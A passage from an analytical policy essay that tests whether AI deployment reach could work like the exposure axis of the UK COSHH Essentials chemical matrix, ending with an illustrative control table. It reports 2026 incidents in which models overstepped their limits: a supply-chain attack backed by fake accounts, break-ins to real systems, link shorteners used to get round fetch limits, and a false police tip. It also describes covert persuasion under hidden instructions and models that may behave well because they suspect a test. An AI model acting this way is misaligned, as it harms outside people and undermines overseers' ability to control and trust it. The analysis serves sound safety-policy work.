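| AI Act: training presumption | Computation used in training | Not counted | Computation stands in for capability |
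| AI Act: Commission designation | Annex XIII criteria | Presumption of high impact at 10,000 business users; end-users counted without a threshold | Yes, by overall judgement |
| Digital Services Act | Average monthly users in the EU | Yes-or-no threshold at 45 million | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Capability: High or Critical | No user threshold; external release and large-scale internal use can add safeguards | Yes, by type of use |
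| OpenAI, framework for the EU code | Capability: three tiers for most risks | Release strategy considered, with no scale | Yes, by judgement |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability levels in early versions; risk reports since 2026 | Not part of the capability levels | No fixed rule |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Tracked and critical capability levels | Not part of the capability levels | No fixed rule |

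The COSHH matrix combines bands of exposure and hazard to select a fixed set of controls. The two EU laws and OpenAI's two frameworks do not combine bands of reach and capability in this way to select safeguards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind grade capability but have no corresponding bands for reach.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is laid out most like COSHH Essentials. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, it lists separate requirements for development, large-scale internal use and external release. But these categories are types of use, and external release covers everything from a few outside testers to the whole public. The AI Act is closer to COSHH Essentials in what it considers, because the Commission can weigh actual user numbers against a model's abilities. But the Act has no table for combining the two, so officials with the same figures could reach different decisions.

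## Whether deployment reach could serve as an exposure axis for AI

Some recent papers come closer than current laws and company policies to combining an AI system's hazard with exposure to it, at least in how they define risk.

### Proposals that include exposure

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) determines the size of an AI risk from hazard (a potential source of harm), exposure (what that source might affect), vulnerability (traits that make some people easier to harm, such as poverty or a lack of education) and response (countermeasures). COSHH Essentials has no separate factor for vulnerability. This omission matters more for a public chatbot, whose users may include children and people in poor health, than for a factory.

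*CORTEX* (2025), a scheme for scoring the risk of AI systems in use, includes an "environmental exposure" modifier, which is 0.80 to 0.90 for systems with high external reach and lower for internal tools. It also rises if a system operates in several jurisdictions or in a sensitive field such as healthcare or policing, so a hospital's internal triage tool and a public recipe chatbot could get similar values for different reasons. A separate modifier reflects the risk that remains after safeguards, much as the Korean CHARM scheme accounts for ventilation a firm already has.

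*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines exposure as how much an organisation or group interacts with or depends on AI systems. Including dependence is useful because a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe and a clinic that can't open without the chatbot each count as one user, but a failure would hurt the clinic far more.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses probability instead of exposure. It multiplies the probability of each hazard by its severity, then recalculates after every safeguard until no undesirable risk remains. This is closer to traditional safety engineering, but the assessor has to know how likely the harm is, a problem HSE avoided by using information a small firm could look up.

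### Matching the parts

An AI version of COSHH Essentials would need a counterpart for each of its inputs.

| Chemical scheme | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Hazard group | The worst harm the model's abilities could cause |
| Amount used | Volume of use, such as conversations or tasks per day |
| Dustiness or volatility | How easily a capability leaves the developer's control |
| Number of workers (in the CB Nanotool, not in COSHH Essentials) | Number of users |
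| Control approach | Safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and restricted access |

The counterpart to dustiness and volatility could have three levels. At the lowest level, the developer runs the model on its own computers, and users can only exchange text with the model. The developer can filter each reply and close accounts. At the middle level, the model also has tools such as a web browser, so it can affect people who never chose to use it. At the highest level, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify the model.

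The number of users is a poor substitute for the amount used. A thousand people who each hold a hundred conversations a day produce the same volume as a hundred thousand people who each hold one. Deployment reach, taken as a count of users, corresponds to the number of workers exposed, which HSE left out of COSHH Essentials. It doesn't measure either of the exposure inputs that HSE included, which are the amount used and the substance's dustiness or volatility.

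### Small effects on many people

HSE ignores the number of people exposed. This works less well for a harm that is trivial for each person but adds up across a population. Political persuasion may be such a harm.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured the effect of a chatbot that covertly argues with its users. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned participants to three groups for eight more weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation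 at the end.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. When opinions are treated as yes-or-no votes on a monthly payment of $1,500, the shifts were 1 percentage point for the covert arguments and 21 for the open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the one-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert arguments may not have changed any votes. Their effect on the opinion scale was only just statistically significant.

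If the one-point estimate is right, a chatbot that reached 2 million voters would shift 20,000 votes. A campaign would need open conversations with about 95,000 people to shift the same number. The 20,000 is probably too high for a campaign that favours one side, because the chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each person already believed, and a one-sided campaign would have fewer opponents to convert. Velez and colleagues still accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election. This is a good reason to consider reach, since an effect too small to notice in any one person could decide a vote.

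The number of users is still a poor measure of how many people receive the message. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the treatment group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Velez and colleagues recommend measuring how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. That measure would be closer to HSE's concentration in air than a count of users is.

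### The chance of a malicious user

More users also make it likelier that at least one of them intends serious harm. If each user independently has a probability *p* of being malicious, the chance that none of *n* users is malicious is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is malicious is therefore:

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

The table assumes, purely for illustration, that one user in a million is malicious.

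| Users | Chance of at least one malicious user | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 10 million | more than 99.99% | 10 |
| 100 million | almost 100% | 100 |

If one user in a million is malicious, then up to about 100,000 users, ten times as many users means about ten times the chance of having at least one malicious user. HSE uses steps of this kind for exposure. Beyond that, the chance levels off. Growth from 10 million to 100 million users hardly changes it, although the expected number of malicious users rises from 10 to 100. If one success would be a catastrophe, the risk is already high at 10 million users. For fraud, where each offender finds new victims, the expected number is the better guide and reach continues to matter.

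The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. A filter with a 99% chance of stopping each malicious user, independently of the others, would cut the chance that a million users include a successful malicious user from 63% to 1%. It would offset a hundredfold growth in users, just as containment is supposed to offset two exposure bands. But once one malicious user finds wording that gets past the filter and posts it online, the filter may stop very few of the others.

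The weakest part of the calculation is *p*, the share of users who are malicious. A developer knows roughly how many users it has but can only guess *p*. If *p* is one in 10,000, a service with only 10,000 users has a 63% chance of having at least one malicious user. People who want to do harm also look for models that can help them, so they may be overrepresented among the first users of a small service. In that case, checking who the users are could reduce the risk more than limiting how many there are.

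### Harm without outside users

In 2026, models also took harmful actions that no user had asked for. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times across the seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyberattack filters off. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them.

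AISI (2026) describes the most serious case in its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that other people will install. It submitted the code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

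Mythos 5 was not commercially available in this configuration and nobody outside the test was using it, so any scale based on users would have given the test its lowest score. Yet if the maintainer had accepted the code, everyone who installed the software could have been at risk. The relevant reach was how many people the model's actions could affect, which depended on internet access and on how many people used the software it attacked.

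Anthropic's own tests caused damage. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but an error had left it connected to the internet. Fortune (2026) reports that in one case, 15 real systems installed a package from Claude within about an hour. One was a security company's malware scanner, which gave Claude access to the company's credentials. In another case, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped when it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) confirms that these incidents happened before deployment.

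In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases that the company considered much less severe than the earlier break-ins, with minimal impact. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

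Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a tip suggesting that it might have information. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic later cut live web access for its internal evaluations, which in COSHH terms controlled the hazard at the source.

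The volume of use still matters when a model has no outside users, because more runs give it more chances to do something unintended. But the conditions of each run seem to matter far more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. A closer review found four incidents of unauthorised access, or about one per 2.3 million flagged transcripts, and no others as severe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in AISI's test.

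The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic counted only severe cases and many of its flagged transcripts may have had no working internet connection. Still, different definitions alone can't easily explain such a large gap. AISI combined a very hard task with open internet access and no cyber filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the rules. An exposure axis that ignored these conditions would leave out most of what made the test dangerous.

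### Open weights and growing use

A developer that hosts a model can withdraw it or add a filter, but once it publishes the weights, it can't do either to the copies people have already downloaded. Users can also retrain those copies to remove the model's refusals. Publishing the weights therefore both increases exposure and weakens the controls, whereas HSE's matrix assumes that the controls stay in place.

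Counting users doesn't work well either. An open-weight model has no outside users when it is released. Later, the developer may know how often people downloaded it from the main website, but not how many copies they passed on or how many people use each copy. One download may serve a single student or a company with a million customers.

COSHH Essentials avoids a similar difficulty with gases by excluding them. A scheme for AI could instead place every open-weight model in its top exposure band on the day of release. That would overstate the exposure of a model that hardly anyone downloads, but a developer can't undo the release if the model later becomes popular.

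A hosted model's reach can also grow beyond the level assessed. An employer who moves from litres of solvent to cubic metres has to order the solvent first, but a chatbot can gain a million users in a few days, or a business customer can build it into an app that millions of people already have. The developer could limit sign-ups and repeat the assessment each time the number of users grows tenfold. A developer could evade such a rule by offering the same model through several small services, much as a firm can get a milder control for toluene by splitting its batches. The rule would therefore have to count the model's users across all of those services.

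### What the chemical matrix relies on

HSE can compare its two axes because the target range and the predicted exposure are both concentrations in air. "Can help a novice make a weapon" and "has 4 million users" have no common unit. Multiplying the harm per use by the number of uses could combine them into expected harm, but for weapons nobody can estimate the harm per use with any confidence.

Persuasion is easier to measure. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) considers both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it, which is close to separating exposure from potency. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared the potency of seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

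The results from Velez and colleagues allow a rough check of whether potency and exposure can be multiplied. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had moved as much as people did after the open conversation, the average shift would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations. The actual shift was 0.034, about a fifth of that. The covert messages were shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Extra messages didn't seem to help. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many messages as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

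A fivefold error would not ruin a scheme with tenfold bands, but it shows that a potency measured in a paid experiment may not apply in everyday use.

A target level is harder to find, because AI has no set of exposure limits to borrow. The EU's user thresholds trigger duties but do not define an acceptable amount of harm. A regulator could set a maximum chance that a system has at least one malicious user. If *p* is one in a million, as assumed, a 1% maximum would allow about 10,000 users and a 10% maximum about 105,000. But these limits would depend on *p*, which is a guess.

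The matrix also needs controls that reduce exposure by a known factor. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) provide one of the few relevant measurements in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the attack on the software maintainer in a simulation and added evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked every time, although when asked separately it usually acknowledged that an attack would do harm. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

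That is roughly an eightfold reduction, close to the tenfold cut that HSE assumes for engineering control. But with only 25 runs, the true attack rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%, a reduction of between threefold and fortyfold. The result also applies to only one instruction, one model and one scenario. The next model may respond quite differently to the same instruction, whereas an extractor that works for this month's solvent will probably work for next month's.

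HSE also treats hazard and exposure as independent, which is reasonable because a liquid's boiling point has little to do with how poisonous it is. Capability and reach are more closely linked. A more capable model tends to attract more customers, and a dangerous ability attracts people who want to misuse it. Persuasion, however, can reduce reach. Participants whose chatbot covertly argued with them were slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company whose chatbot argued harder might lose some users. A table can still work if its axes are somewhat correlated, but a band based only on the number of users would not show a rise in the share who are malicious.

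Finally, a COSHH Essentials user knows the inputs before the work begins, but exposure to an AI model is hard to predict. Velez and colleagues knew exactly how many people would use their chatbot and had tested it extensively. They expected nearly everyone in the treatment group to encounter the message, but after five weeks only a third had, so they added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics. A developer with millions of users and no control over what they discuss would find exposure even harder to predict.

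Reach therefore falls short on all five counts, though by different amounts. Better measurement could improve the estimates of exposure and of how well safeguards work. Setting the missing target requires a political decision about how much harm is acceptable, which more data alone won't settle.

### A fixed row for the gravest capabilities

A supporter of the reach axis could accept that user numbers are irrelevant to some dangers and treat those dangers like HSE's group E. A model that could help cause mass deaths or break into well-protected systems would then need specialist review even if it had no outside users, and reach would be used to grade only the milder harms. Some developers' policies already require safeguards for dangerous capabilities before release.

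This answers much of the objection from the 2026 incidents. Mythos 5 would be in the fixed row because of its hacking ability, so specialists would have to approve the test environment before anyone ran it. AISI's remedies are similar. It now requires evaluators to justify internet access, and it is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test.

The false police tip fits the graded part of the table. The ability to fill in a form is not very dangerous, and one false tip did little damage. But if a million people used a model that occasionally submitted such forms, the police would have a serious problem.

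The fixed row works only if the developer finds the dangerous capability. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of part of their analysis because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, the developer could place it in too low a row, where it would get weaker safeguards if it had few users. An AI scheme could guard against this as the CB Nanotool does, by giving unknown properties a high default score.

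As models improve, more of them will reach the most serious hazard level in at least one area. If a model's highest level determined all its controls, as a chemical's does, nearly every leading model might need specialist review, as every workplace in the Korean study did under COSHH Essentials. Developers could avoid this by assessing each kind of harm separately. A model might then need specialist review for its hacking ability but a lesser set of safeguards, graded by reach, for its influence on opinion.

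### An illustrative matrix

The table below is only an illustration. Its classes, user bands and controls are invented, and nobody has tested them.

| Class of harm | Band 1: up to 10,000 users | Band 2: up to 1 million users | Band 3: over 1 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: easy to notice and put right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Moderate: small effects that can add up, such as persuasion | 1 | 2 | 3 |
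| Serious: grave harm to individuals, such as large-scale fraud | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gravest: mass deaths or attacks on well-protected systems | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The numbers stand for these controls:

- 1: terms of use and a way to report problems;
- 2: automated filters and regular checks on a sample of conversations;
- 3: the measures in 2, plus independent audits and human approval before the model acts on outside systems;
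- 4: specialist review before any use, including tests.

Two further rules deal with how easily a capability escapes. A model with tools that can affect outside systems moves up one band, and a model with open weights is in band 3 from the day of release.

A company assistant that searches internal documents for 2,000 employees and can't act outside the company needs only control 1 if its likely harms are minor. If the developer published the model's weights, the required control would rise to 2 even before anyone downloaded them.

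A public chatbot that discusses politics and has 50 million users is in the moderate class and band 3, so it needs control 3. The audits would be useful here because, as Velez and colleagues point out, outside observers could detect covert persuasion by checking whether a chatbot starts to give more political answers to the same prompts. If the chatbot had 5,000 users, it would need only control 1, although its effect on each user would be the same.

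The third system is an unreleased model with strong hacking skills, which twelve testers run with internet access. It is in the gravest class, so it needs control 4. If the testers had underestimated it and put it in the serious class, its few users would place it in band 1 and its tools would move it to band 2. It would then need control 3, which requires a person to approve each action on an outside system. That might have stopped an attack like the one in AISI's test. Without the rule about tools, it would need only control 2, which checks a sample of conversations, and those checks might come too late.

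In the three graded rows, the control number is the row number plus the band number minus 2, with a minimum of 1. This resembles HSE's formula, but the steps here don't correspond to anything measurable. The table can rank systems, but it can't show that 50 million people under control 3 are as safe as 5,000 under control 1.

The user bands can also rank systems in the wrong order. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. At that rate, an assistant with 50 million users who each had one conversation would produce about 250,000 conversations about elections. A voting-advice chatbot with 500,000 users would produce twice as many, yet it falls in band 2 and gets the weaker control. Bands based on the number of relevant conversations would reverse that order, but the developer would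 have to count those conversations after launch.
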